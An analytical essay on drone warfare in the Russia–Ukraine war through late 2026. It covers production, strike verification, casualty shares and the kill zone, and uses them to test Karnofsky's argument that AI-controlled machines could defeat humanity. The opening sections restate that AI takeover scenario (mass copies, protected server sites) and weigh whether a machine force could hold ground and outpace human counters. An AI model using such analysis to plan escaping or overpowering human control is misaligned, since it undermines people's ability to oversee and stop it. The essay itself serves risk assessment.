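# Drone warfare in the Russia–Ukraine war as evidence about automated militaries

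## The drone war and the question it is used to answer

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the two countries were still fighting in early December 2026. By then, both armies were using drones for much of their scouting, supply and killing. Drones, also called unmanned systems, are vehicles with no person aboard that operate in the air, on land or at sea. Armed forces elsewhere study the war to learn how to use drones and how to stop them. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) also look to the war for evidence on whether people could take back control by force if AI systems of roughly human ability controlled weapons and robots.

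Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs could win a conflict with humanity even if they were no smarter than people. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, gives the argument. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, buy more hardware and do research. Karnofsky also expected that people would by then have spread AI through the economy, possibly giving it direct control of many robots and weapons. If people tried to switch off the servers, he thought a large population of AIs would find some property safe from shutdown and build up from there.

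The post assumes that the AIs coordinate against humanity and leaves their reasons to other writing. It also describes routes to victory besides robots, including recruiting human allies, breaking into computer systems and developing biological weapons, so a finding that robots fight badly would weaken the argument without refuting it.

Nobody has observed a war between people and AI-controlled machines. The war in Ukraine comes closest because two industrial states are using unmanned systems against each other in very large numbers, and each is trying hard to defeat the other's. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on 38 interviews, calls it the first conflict in which such systems have been used at this scale and tempo. It still differs from Karnofsky's case because people command both armies.

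### The machines

Most drones over the front are small aircraft. Reconnaissance drones carry cameras that show artillery crews and other drone pilots where the enemy is. The simplest are hobby quadcopters. The pilot of an FPV ("first-person view") drone steers by its camera, usually through goggles, and in most cases crashes the drone into a vehicle or a soldier. A radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026). Heavy multirotor drones work mostly at night. Ukraine's Vampire carries up to 15 kilograms as far as 40 kilometres, and its crews use it to drop bombs, lay mines and bring food and ammunition to infantry that trucks cannot reach.

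Loitering munitions, such as Russia's Lancet, circle over an area until a target appears and then dive on it. Long-range attack drones are fixed-wing aircraft that fly tens to thousands of kilometres and explode on targets such as refineries and power stations. The best known is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself. Interceptor drones destroy other drones in flight. By Molloy's figures they cost between $1,000 and $5,000 each, while an air-defence missile can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Ground robots carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines or fire weapons. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, put the price of a typical Ukrainian ground robot at about $24,000 in mid-2026. Ukraine has also attacked Russian warships with unmanned boats full of explosives.

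Nearly all of these machines need a connection to a person, usually by radio, and each side attacks the other's connections. This electronic warfare consists chiefly of jamming, which drowns a signal in noise, and spoofing, which sends a false one. Engineers have found two main ways around it. A fibre-optic drone takes its commands through a thin glass cable that it unspools in flight. Terminal guidance software steers a drone through the last stretch to a target, in most cases one that a person has chosen.

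### From 2022 to December 2026

The war began with columns of Russian armoured vehicles on the roads to Ukrainian cities. Ukraine had a few large armed drones, the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, and a growing collection of hobby quadcopters. Loitering munitions attracted attention early. In March, Fortune (2022) reported that an operator still chose their targets and that they appealed because they cost far less than the Predator, a large American drone that can cost tens of millions of dollars. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones that year, according to Molloy. Russia bought Shahed drones from Iran, along with the technology to make them.

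FPV drones spread through both armies in 2023, and at times they made up for Ukraine's shortage of artillery shells. In 2024 the improvised effort became an industry. Ukrainian brigades formed their own drone companies, and Ukraine set up the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate military branch that Molloy describes as the first of its kind. Jamming grew along with the number of drones. In March 2024 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov documented Russian FPVs controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot block.

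By 2025 more than 500 Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, 900 times the 2022 figure of 5,000, though Molloy does not specify what types of drone the earlier figure covers. Fibre-optic drones became common on both sides. The kill zone, the belt on both sides of the front where drones see and can strike almost anything that moves, grew deep enough to change how armies move. In mid-2026 the Hoover Institution put its depth at 20 to 50 kilometres. Small infantry assaults have largely replaced attacks with armour. Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) describes a Ukrainian tank commander who once fought other tanks in the open and now keeps his T-72 under netting and uses it as a fixed gun.

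In 2026 drone makers put more software on board so that a machine can keep working when jamming or delay cuts off its operator, as Small Wars Journal's *Ukraine Bets on AI* (2026) describes. Ground robots also moved from trials into daily use. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, reported more than 7,000 robot missions in January alone, most of them probably supply and evacuation runs. In April President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that unmanned systems had taken a Russian position without infantry. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, responded that for the foreseeable future ground robots would support infantry more than replace it.

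The latest reports describe a war close to deadlock. Russian forces spent the autumn trying to break through around Dobropillia, in the Donbas, and had failed by the start of December, according to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026). American-mediated talks were under way at the same time. Russia's net gain in November was less than 20 square kilometres, according to figures from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, cited in *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an* (Saillofest, 2026). Despite the heavy use of machines in this war, the attackers still advance on foot. A Ukrainian brigade near Lyman said Russian soldiers were trying to slip through its lines in groups of two to four, according to *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes* (Vivdych, 2026).

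### Remote piloting, task automation and an AI-directed fleet

News reports about "robots" and "AI drones" in Ukraine often conflate three things, and what the war can show about AI depends on which one a report describes.

Most drones in this war are remotely piloted, meaning that a person steers them from a distance. In April 2026 Fedorov announced wider use of a system that lets people fly interceptors from hundreds or even thousands of kilometres away. The pilot is out of danger but still makes every decision in the flight.

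Task automation means that software takes over one part of the job, such as navigating, tracking a moving vehicle, flying the final approach or sorting information. Ukraine's Avengers platform, for example, goes through drone and camera video and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, while people check the targets and allocate the munitions, according to The Cipher Brief, a security news site. The most automated systems are autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. It is hard to establish how far they have developed in Ukraine. In February, Fortune (2023) described "drone hunters" there that tracked and disabled other drones with no operator involved. But a member of a Ukrainian unit that flies 14 types of interceptor later told Molloy that manufacturers were working towards full autonomy and had not reached it. The two accounts may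 concern different machines. In either case, the software handles a single engagement, and a commander has decided where to send the drone and why.

An AI-directed fleet would operate without human command. AI would set its missions, choose what to attack and what to leave alone, coordinate the machines, commit reserves and manage supplies. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, suggests that the next wars may depend on a network of machines that adapts faster than any human operator. Observers have not described an AI-directed fleet in Ukraine.

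Karnofsky asks about an AI-directed fleet, but almost all the evidence from Ukraine is about remote piloting and task automation. The war is therefore good evidence about what cheap machines can physically do, and much weaker evidence about how well an AI would command them. This gap does not favour either side of the argument. Some limits on drone forces today come from their need for people. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told The Kyiv Independent that Russia reached only 16% of its target over four months of recruiting students to operate drones. An AI that could copy itself would not have that problem. But human pilots and commanders currently supply judgement that no software in Ukraine has had to supply for a whole force.

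### Five claims to test

Whether a machine force could defeat a human one is too large a question for any single kind of evidence. It is easier to handle as five claims, each of which could turn out true or false without the others:

1. Machines can do most of the killing.
2. Machines can take and hold ground.
3. Machines can fight without a link to a person.
4. A machine force can do without people to build and maintain it.
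5. People cannot find counters in time.

The first claim has the most support so far. A French Institute of International Relations report cited by Reuters estimated that drones caused up to 80% of casualties in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2022. But people flew nearly all of those drones, so the figure doesn't settle the third claim.

Analysts disagree most about whether drones can hold ground. Molloy repeats the common army view that they cannot, and says the job needs a person, or at least a machine, on the land itself. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, expected ground drones to struggle too, and compared them to tanks without infantry in a report carried by the American broadcaster KRDO. The Hoover Institution found aerial drones less useful for taking and holding ground, but added that Ukraine increasingly uses armed ground robots for this.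 The task would also be smaller for AIs than for an army conquering a country, because in Karnofsky's account they at first need only to protect the places that house their servers and factories.

One of Molloy's interviewees said that people would still have to control drones because there are substantial legal barriers to letting a machine choose and engage a target. Those barriers give armies a reason to hold back, but they would not restrain a hostile AI. We can therefore infer little from armies' restraint about what drones could do without a link to an operator.

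The fourth claim matters because it gives people a way to win without a battle. A fleet that depends on human mechanics and human-run factories can't keep operating without them. War Room cites the military analyst Michael Kofman as saying that drones break down and people have to repair and redeploy them. Drones also have a long supply chain, and Molloy reports an almost total dependence on China for some components, including magnets, motors and processors.

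The fifth claim is about speed. Both armies have repeatedly countered each other's drones, and one of Molloy's interviewees measured the pace of change in weeks. But both states had working industries, and their soldiers could observe a new weapon for some time before it had a decisive effect. A sudden attack might leave defenders without a working industry or the time to study the weapon.

### Selective publication

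The main weakness of this evidence is that most of it comes from the two armies, which both publish selectively. Meduza reported in December 2026 that the peace talks had intensified the information war, with Kyiv and Moscow each trying to persuade Washington that it was winning. According to The New York Times' *Killer robots are coming, and the battlefield will never look the same*, Ukraine also wants to show Western partners that an outnumbered army can stay in the fight, and to promote its arms industry, which gives it further reasons to advertise its robots. Footage of FPV strikes fills social media on both sides, but nobody has the same incentive to post the flights that missed.

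Outside analysts have the same problem because they work from the same material. The estimate of almost 2,000 Russian casualties a day in October 2026, reported in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026), comes from Ukraine. Molloy's interviewees were all Ukrainian or Australian citizens, so the study has no accounts from Russian soldiers to compare with theirs. Analysts even place the front line differently. The Institute for the Study of War found a small net Russian gain for November, but *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) found a net Russian loss in each of the six weeks to 30 November, using a front line based on Ukrainian military data. The difference may come from the data or from the rules about when ground counts as taken.

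The evidence for the five claims is probably biased in two directions. Robot assaults are usually announced only when they succeed, which makes the machines look better than they are. Both sides also hide methods that work, probably including their most capable software, to keep the enemy from copying or countering them.

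## What production, strike and casualty records show

The evidence that drones cause most of the deaths in Ukraine comes mainly from official records of drones built, targets hit and soldiers lost. Ukraine publishes far more of these records than Russia does, and the casualties it publishes are Russian. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about what Ukrainian drones do to Russian soldiers, or at least about what Ukraine reports, but much less about what Russian drones do to Ukrainian soldiers.

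### Production and use

Ukraine's drone output has roughly doubled every year since 2023. The country made 800,000 drones that year, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). *Game of drones* (2025), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, projected more than 4.5 million for 2025, including more than 2 million FPV drones. Molloy's figure of 4.5 million FPV drones for that year therefore probably covers every type. In December 2025 the then defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, expected the army to have received 3 million FPV drones by the end of the year, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025).

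The government's target for 2026 was 7 million drones of all types, and Ukraine has probably passed it. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that in July Zelensky put production at 10 million a year and the new goal at 20 million. In late November Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, excluding bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors (RBC-Ukraine, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, 2026). Neither figure is a count, and Zelensky's annual rate may be closer to what the factories can make than to what they have made. In January, Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council had already put capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year (*Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025*, 2026).

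Deliveries are a third measure. In October the defence ministry announced that its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. Powers (2026) reported this under the misleading headline *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. Receiving 3.7 times as many drones is an increase of 270%, and one agency's deliveries are not the country's production, since volunteers also buy drones for the army. Quality also varies. OSW describes makeshift home workshops and more than 250 models in the Unmanned Systems Forces alone, so some of the drones in any production total will have been of little use at the front.

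Russia publishes less about its drone production than Ukraine does. In July 2024 its defence minister, Andrei Belousov, claimed that the country was making nearly 4,000 FPV drones a day (Savage, *Ukraine conflict*, 2024). In April 2025 Vladimir Putin said that more than 1.5 million drones of various types had been delivered in 2024, and admitted that the army still did not have enough (Ukrainska Pravda, *Putin admits shortage of FPV drones despite daily frontline deliveries*, 2025).

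Estimates of Russian output in 2025 disagree. Ukrainian intelligence thought Russia was aiming for 2 million FPV drones that year, according to The Kyiv Independent (2025). Ukraine's General Staff later reported that Russia planned to make more than 7 million in 2026, 3 million more than the year before, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026). This implies about 4 million in 2025, twice the supposed goal. Russia's statistics office recorded average growth of 68% in the output of drones and related systems in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Ukrainian News (2026). A 68% rise from 1.5 million would give only 2.5 million. The official index may track the value of output rather than the number of aircraft, so a shift towards cheap FPV drones could explain part of the gap.

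The evidence for Russia's 2026 plan is firmer, because Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, gave specific figures from military intelligence: 7.3 million FPV drones and 7.8 million warheads. *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs* (Romanenko, 2026) reported the figures in May, but they are still an enemy's account of a plan. Whichever estimates are right, both countries are now making small drones by the million, and neither has a large lead.

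Less is known about how many drones the armies use. The usual figure for Ukraine, 9,000 a day, comes from Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who headed electronic and cyber warfare on the General Staff. DroneXL (2025) reported it in October 2025 from a conference webcast. Pavlenko gave Bloomberg a range of 7,000 to 9,000, according to *Drone war*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET. The total includes reconnaissance and logistics drones as well as strike drones. A reconnaissance quadcopter can fly many times, so the total is not a count of drones lost.

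In mid-2026 the Hoover Institution still wrote that Ukraine "expends" 9,000 drones a day. That is about 3.3 million a year, which fits Ukrainian output in 2025 but is only a third of the 10 million that Zelensky announced for 2026, so the figure is probably well out of date.

Counts of long-range attack drones are somewhat better, because each side reports what the other launches. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, recorded an average of 85 Russian Shaheds a day in January 2025 and 170 to 190 a day in November. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drones every day* (2026), which draws partly on the Russian defence ministry's briefings, reports that Ukraine's monthly launches rose from 110 in January 2024 to more than 7,000 in March 2026.

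### How Ukraine verifies a strike

Most of Ukraine's figures for drone strikes come from a single system, which Rushton (2026) describes in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*. Units upload video of each strike to Delta, the army's digital battlefield system, and Brave1, a government defence-technology cluster, checks it. Each confirmed hit earns the unit ePoints, which it can exchange for drones, jammers and other equipment on an internal marketplace. In *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says it also uses the points to find out which units and technologies work best.

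A count in which every entry is supported by video is better evidence than a commander's estimate, but most of the count's biases raise the share of casualties that Ukraine credits to drones.

Drones film their own attacks. A reconnaissance drone can also film where a shell lands, but many shells and mines wound people off camera. If artillery injures a soldier and an FPV drone then kills him, the clearest video comes from the FPV drone.

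A second problem is that units earn points towards equipment for each kill they can prove. The checkers see only video, so they have to judge whether a man who falls is dead, seriously wounded or stunned. When two crews attack the same soldier a few minutes apart, someone has to recognise him in both clips to avoid counting him twice. The checkers also work for the government that publishes the totals. The people who supply the data and the people who approve it therefore both benefit from a high number, though none of this shows that the count is badly wrong.

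Other errors push the count down. An FPV drone's camera stops working when the drone explodes, so a crew often needs a second drone overhead to show the result. Video of a strike on a dugout may show only smoke. Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, argues that the real toll must be higher because the pilots count only losses verified in Delta (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine’s drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*).

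Commanders' decisions about what to attack also affect the trend. The Unmanned Systems Forces want at least 30% of the targets they engage to be enemy personnel, and over 11 months they reached 29.59% (90,470 of 305,700 targets), according to UNITED24 Media (2026), a Ukrainian state-run outlet. The Kyiv Independent (2026) reported that Brovdi told The Economist Ukraine was increasingly aiming at soldiers rather than equipment. When casualties rise after such a decision, part of the rise comes from the choice of target and is not evidence that drones have become deadlier.

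### The count of 302,000

The Ukrainian defence ministry's main casualty figure is 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded by drones between 1 January and 25 October 2026. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives monthly figures, which range from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March and add up to 301,740. They agree with the ministry's earlier total of 211,600 to the end of July, reported in Levytska's *Ukrainian drones increased Russian military losses in July* (2026).

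The ministry revises its numbers. In June it reported 31,530 casualties for May, according to another UNITED24 Media report (2026), and in October it lowered the figure to 30,548. The 3% reduction suggests that checking continues after the first announcement, but it doesn't show whether the checks catch most errors.

It is also unclear how badly wounded a soldier must be to count. Most of the ministry's statements refer to soldiers "killed or seriously wounded", but the July statement refers to "irrecoverable and sanitary" losses. In military usage, sanitary losses normally include any wounded soldier who has to leave the line for treatment.

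Strikes grew much faster than casualties during 2026. Ukraine recorded more than 257,000 verified strikes in October, almost 2.5 times the January number, according to h.ua's *Безпілотники України уразили понад 2 млн цілей у 2026 році* (2026), a digest of Ukrainian news reports. Daily casualties from drones rose by only about a sixth between the same two months. The share of verified targets that were people fell from roughly 29% in January to 13% in October.

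This is probably because the targets include Russian drones, which Ukraine has been shooting down in greater numbers, and because Russian assault groups are now so small that it is harder to hit many soldiers at once. By 11 August, Ukraine had verified more than 260,000 hits on Russian drones since the start of the year, according to UK Defence Journal (2026). Firsov put the assault groups at 30 to 50 men early in the war. If the enemy can spread out, doubling the number of drones is unlikely to double enemy casualties.

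Counts from a single branch can rise while the total for all units stays flat. The Unmanned Systems Forces reported striking more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November 2026 and more than 50,000 over the autumn, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). Their April count was 10,581. But the daily total for all Ukrainian drone units was just over 1,100 in both April and October, so other units must have recorded fewer casualties as the Unmanned Systems Forces recorded more, perhaps because crews or sectors of the front were reassigned. November's count is still far below Syrskyi's goal, reported by Forces News (2026), of up to 50,000 casualties a month from the Unmanned Systems Forces by the end of 2026.

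Recruitment figures can be used to roughly check Ukraine's casualty count. According to Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, Russia recruited or mobilised 148,400 people between December 2025 and April 2026, while drones alone killed or seriously wounded 156,735. If drones cause 70% of Russian casualties, total losses over those five months were about 224,000. The Russian force would then have shrunk by about 75,000, unless many of the seriously wounded returned to duty. Russia kept attacking through the autumn, so either many of the wounded did return, or Ukraine's casualty count is too high, or its recruitment estimate is too low.

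### Shares of what?

Officials and analysts have attributed from 60% to 95% of the damage in this war to drones, but the figures in the table below measure different things. The highest share comes from Fedorov, who was no longer defence minister when Thomas (2026) reported it in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. The figure for targets comes from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026), and the highest casualty estimate comes from an analysis of Russian losses by Euromaidan Press (2026).

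| Share due to drones | Share of what | Whose losses | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–80% | Soldiers killed and wounded | Both armies | Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, January 2026 |
| 70–80% | Soldiers killed and wounded | Russian | OSW, October 2025 |
| About 70% | Soldiers killed or severely wounded | Russian | Rushton, for September 2026 |
| 60%, FPV drones only | "Losses", not defined | Russian | Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, January 2026 |
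| Up to 90%, FPV drones only | Casualties | Russian | Euromaidan Press, mid-2026 |
| Nearly 85% | Military targets destroyed at the front | Russian | OSW, October 2025 |
| More than 90% | Targets hit, of all kinds | Russian | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, June 2026 |
| Over 95% | Battlefield strikes | Russian | Thomas, quoting Fedorov, September 2026 |

A strike on an empty truck hits one target but causes no casualties, while a single shell that lands among five men may cause five. Suppose that drones make 95 strikes that each wound one soldier, while artillery makes five strikes that each wound five. Drones then account for 95% of the strikes and 79% of the casualties. Fedorov's 95% and Latvia's 70–80% could therefore both be correct. Although the figures have different dates, they don't show that the drones' share rose from 75% to 95% during 2026.

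The share of casualties caused by drones is the relevant figure for whether machines can do most of the killing, and estimates cluster around 70–80%. These estimates are less independent than they look. OSW took its range from a New York Times article of March 2025, and Latvia's report does not give a source. Rushton calculated 70% for September by dividing the Ukrainian ministry's video-based count of 32,739 drone casualties by the Ukrainian General Staff's estimate of 46,230 total casualties. When UK Defence Journal compared the two bodies' figures for downed drones, it warned against treating their systems as equivalent, and the same caution applies here.

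The conclusion that drones cause most Russian casualties would hold even if the records contained fairly large errors. If a quarter of September's recorded drone casualties were false, drones would still account for 53% of the General Staff's total. Drones' share of Ukrainian casualties is less certain. Russia has more artillery, so one would expect drones to cause a smaller share of Ukrainian casualties, but the Latvian bureau gives the same range for both armies.

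### Evidence from outside the armies

Surgeons could in principle check these shares by recording which weapon caused each wound, but few have published that information. *Pattern of blast injuries*, a 2026 systematic review, found only a few studies of injuries from the current conflicts, with little detail about how the explosions happened. *Integrative Rehabilitation for War-Related Polytrauma*, a review of treatment for the war's wounded, describes injuries mainly from blasts and does not separate drones from other explosives. *War's youngest victims*, a study of wounded children in Kharkiv, combined blast and shelling injuries into one category because the people recording the data had trouble telling them apart.

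The location of wounds might help show which weapons caused them. *The Evolution of Terrorism‐Related Injuries in the Sahel* found that roadside bombs mostly injure the legs and pelvis, while drones attack from above or the side and cause more wounds to the head, neck and arms. A 2025 study of Ukrainian soldiers, cited in the blast-injury review, found that wounds to the limbs, face, neck and head were the most common. That pattern fits drones, but it also fits shell fragments hitting soldiers whose body armour protects the chest, so it does little to show which of the two caused the wounds.

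Hospital records are also limited because they cover only people who reach a hospital. If drones stop medics from collecting the wounded, the men drones hurt worst never appear in the data, and a surgical study would understate the harm drones do. The video record probably overstates it, so an ideal check would use both.

Researchers can use counts of named dead, compiled from obituaries and graves, to check claimed death totals without relying on either army. To check the share killed by drones, they would also need the cause of each death. Photographs of wrecked vehicles can confirm losses, but they may not show the cause if, for example, a tank hit a mine and was then struck by three FPV drones.

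The Latvian estimate, from an intelligence service friendly to Ukraine and with its own information, is the best available check on the totals. It put Russian killed and seriously wounded at more than 25,000 a month in 2025. Syrskyi's total of 416,550 Russian losses for that year, cited by Euromaidan Press, comes to about 34,700 a month. The two may define a casualty differently, and the Latvian figure is a minimum, but it is still more than a quarter lower.

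### Deaths and survival times

Ukrainian officials also report that a growing share of Russian casualties die. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* (2026), Zelensky, citing intelligence, has said that 62% of casualties are killed and 38% wounded, and senior commanders put the share killed as high as 70%. The outlet acknowledges that there are no official statistics on Russian deaths. In earlier wars the wounded usually far outnumbered the dead, so 62% would be a sharp change.

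The evidence that a larger share of Russian casualties are now dying is thin, though a rise is plausible because drones can return to a wounded man and the kill zone makes it dangerous to fetch him. Syrskyi estimated that about 110,000 of the 416,550 Russian casualties in 2025 had died, which is 26%. A jump from 26% to 62% within a year is hard to believe, and Euromaidan Press notes that Syrskyi's estimate conflicts with a ratio he had given for 2024. Euromaidan Press's own figure for June 2026 is 26,200 deaths out of 39,300 casualties, exactly two-thirds. It appears to have applied an assumed ratio to the total, in which case the figure is not evidence for that ratio.

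Part of the rise could also come from how casualties are defined. A count of "killed or seriously wounded" leaves out the lightly wounded, which raises the share of deaths. Relying on video raises it further, because a motionless body is easier to confirm than a wounded man who has crawled into a cellar. A named count of the dead could be used to test the claim, because 62% of 302,000 would mean about 187,000 deaths from drones alone in less than ten months.

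*Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* (CBS News, 2026) reports an estimate from Russian military bloggers that soldiers survive an average of 20 to 35 minutes once they reach certain parts of the front. This is not a typical soldier's life expectancy. Ukraine's own total for Russian casualties in September, from all weapons, was about 1,540 a day. If every one of those men had lasted 20 to 35 minutes, only 20 to 40 of them would have been exposed at any given moment, along a front of more than 1,200 kilometres. The estimate can describe a few very dangerous approaches at most. The bloggers also have no way to time most deaths, and quick deaths attract more comment than long survival.

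### Drones used per casualty

By a rough estimate from these records, Ukraine uses about nine drones for each Russian casualty. The 302,000 casualties over the 298 days from 1 January to 25 October come to about 1,000 a day, and Ukraine uses 9,000 drones a day.

The main weakness in this calculation is the figure of 9,000 drones a day, which dates from October 2025. A year later Ukraine was recording about 8,300 verified strikes a day. If it had still been using 9,000 drones a day, including those that carried cameras or food, more than nine in ten would have hit something, whereas OSW estimated that 60–80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets. A bomber can hit several targets in one flight, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

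A better estimate starts from December 2025, when Pavlenko's figure was recent. According to Forces News, Ukraine reported 107,000 hits that month, or about 3,450 a day. That is 38 hits for every 100 drones used. At the same ratio, the strikes of October 2026 would have taken about 21,600 drones a day, or nearly 8 million a year, which is close to Firsov's estimate of FPV production. October's casualties came to about 1,100 a day, so Ukraine would have used roughly 20 drones per casualty.

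Most of those drones had other jobs, such as scouting, carrying supplies and hitting vehicles or other drones. If people are as easy to hit as the average target, the ratio of 38 hits per 100 drones means that a hit on a soldier takes two or three drones. The result is about three drones for the attack itself and about 20 for everything the drone force does, and the original figure of nine falls between them. All of the inputs are Ukrainian claims. If the true number of casualties were half the claimed number, both results would double. The estimate also does not account for artillery and mines, which help by limiting where soldiers can move.

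The higher number is more useful for thinking about a machine army, because an army without people would also need machines for scouting, supply and air defence. At 20 drones per casualty, a million drones would cause about 50,000 casualties among soldiers who keep advancing into a strip of ground under surveillance. Ukraine can make that many drones in about six weeks at its 2026 rate. A force that had captured a stock of drones but not the factories would quickly use up its supply.

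## What the movement of the front shows

The movement of the front in Ukraine only partly supports the idea that better drones win wars. Russia's advance sped up in 2025, when its drone units had largely caught up with Ukraine's, and stopped in 2026, after Ukraine pulled ahead again. But Ukraine has taken back little land. Russian forces lost a net 300 square kilometres or so between March and November 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) figures that Saillofest reports. Russia holds about 120,000 square kilometres.

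### How the kill zone works

Reconnaissance drones watch the ground on both sides of the front almost continuously, using thermal cameras at night. An FPV drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in six minutes, so anyone the reconnaissance drones spot in the open has only minutes to find cover.

This means that massed armoured assaults, the usual way to break through a defended line, now bring very heavy losses. Tanks need time and open ground to assemble, and drones take away the surprise. Ukraine's General Staff claimed 3,678 Russian tank losses in 2024 and 1,813 in 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Russia now loses more soldiers than it recruits* attributes the fall to Russia sending fewer tanks to the front. Outside analysts have confirmed only about a third of the tank losses Ukraine has announced since 2022, so the claims are high, but the decline is probably real. Russia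 still attacks with armour occasionally. It opened its spring 2026 offensive with mechanised assaults around Lyman, but ISW recorded no significant advance there.

Supply has changed in the same way. *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine*, a January 2026 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that vehicles could hardly move within 15 kilometres of the front and that infantry had to walk 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions. In June a Ukrainian drone commander near Kostiantynivka, in the Donbas, said the opposing Russian forces supplied their forward positions with light vehicles, ground robots and heavy bomber drones. Russian FPV drones were also laying mines on the Ukrainian supply roads.

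In June 2025 Russia began to replace high-casualty infantry assaults with infiltration, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 31, 2025* (2025). Groups of one to three soldiers, which are hard to find because they are so small, slip between Ukrainian positions, which are far apart because Ukraine is short of infantry. The soldiers hide in cellars or woods and wait for others to join them. They prefer rain, fog and snow, which hamper drones.

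Infiltrators can get behind a position, but a few soldiers can't hold much ground there. In August 2025 Russian groups penetrated deep towards Dobropillia. ISW (2025) reported at the time that Russian military bloggers were warning that the penetration was too narrow for its depth and open to counterattack. Too few reinforcements arrived, probably in part because they would have had to cross the same kill zone as the first groups. Ukraine retook about 70 square kilometres.

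The zone has deepened mainly because drones fly further. In 2023 and 2024, few FPV drones flew much beyond ten kilometres. Later figures come from different kinds of observation. One, for February 2026, comes from Euromaidan Press' *Russia's war is getting cheaper*, an analysis of Ukrainian military statistics.

| Date | Distance | What the figure describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early spring 2025 | About 7 km | Range of Russian fibre-optic drones | ISW |
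| Summer 2025 | About 20 km | Range of Russian fibre-optic drones | ISW |
| December 2025 | 50–60 km | Range of the newest Russian fibre-optic drones | ISW |
| January 2026 | 15 km | Distance from the front within which vehicles can hardly move | CSIS |
| February 2026 | 15–20 km | Depth of the kill zone | Euromaidan Press |
| June 2026 | About 25 km | Reach of Ukraine's kill zone near Kostiantynivka, by a Ukrainian commander's account | ISW |
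| Mid-2026 | 20–50 km | Depth of the kill zone | Hoover Institution |

Some of these figures may cover only one side of the front and others both, so part of the growth could come from differing definitions. The kill zone does not reach as far as the longest-range drones can fly, because stopping nearly all movement takes many drones, and the number of drones falls with distance from the front.

### How fast the front moves

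ISW, which maps the front from published video, satellite images and reports by both sides, found that Russia seized 3,604 square kilometres of Ukraine in 2024 and 4,831 in 2025. The daily average rose by about a third, from 9.9 to 13.2 square kilometres. DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping group, put the 2025 total at 4,336, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s January assault pace drops just 4%*. AFP reached more than 5,600 by adding land that Moscow claimed to ISW's data, as The Moscow Times (2026) reported. All three totals for 2025 are less than 1% of Ukraine.

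The table gives distances for four offensives measured by CSIS and two stages of one campaign described by ISW. CSIS measured the straight-line distance the front had shifted.

| Offensive | Period | Distance | Metres a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasiv Yar | February 2024 – January 2026 | About 10 km | 15 |
| Kupiansk | November 2024 – January 2026 | 9.5 km | 23 |
| Through Toretsk | 14 months to August 2025 | About 10 km | 24 |
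| Toretsk towards Kostiantynivka | August 2025 – June 2026 | About 9 km | 29 |
| Pokrovsk | February 2024 – January 2026 | Just under 50 km | 70 |
| Huliaipole | November 2025 – January 2026 | 18.5 km | 297 |

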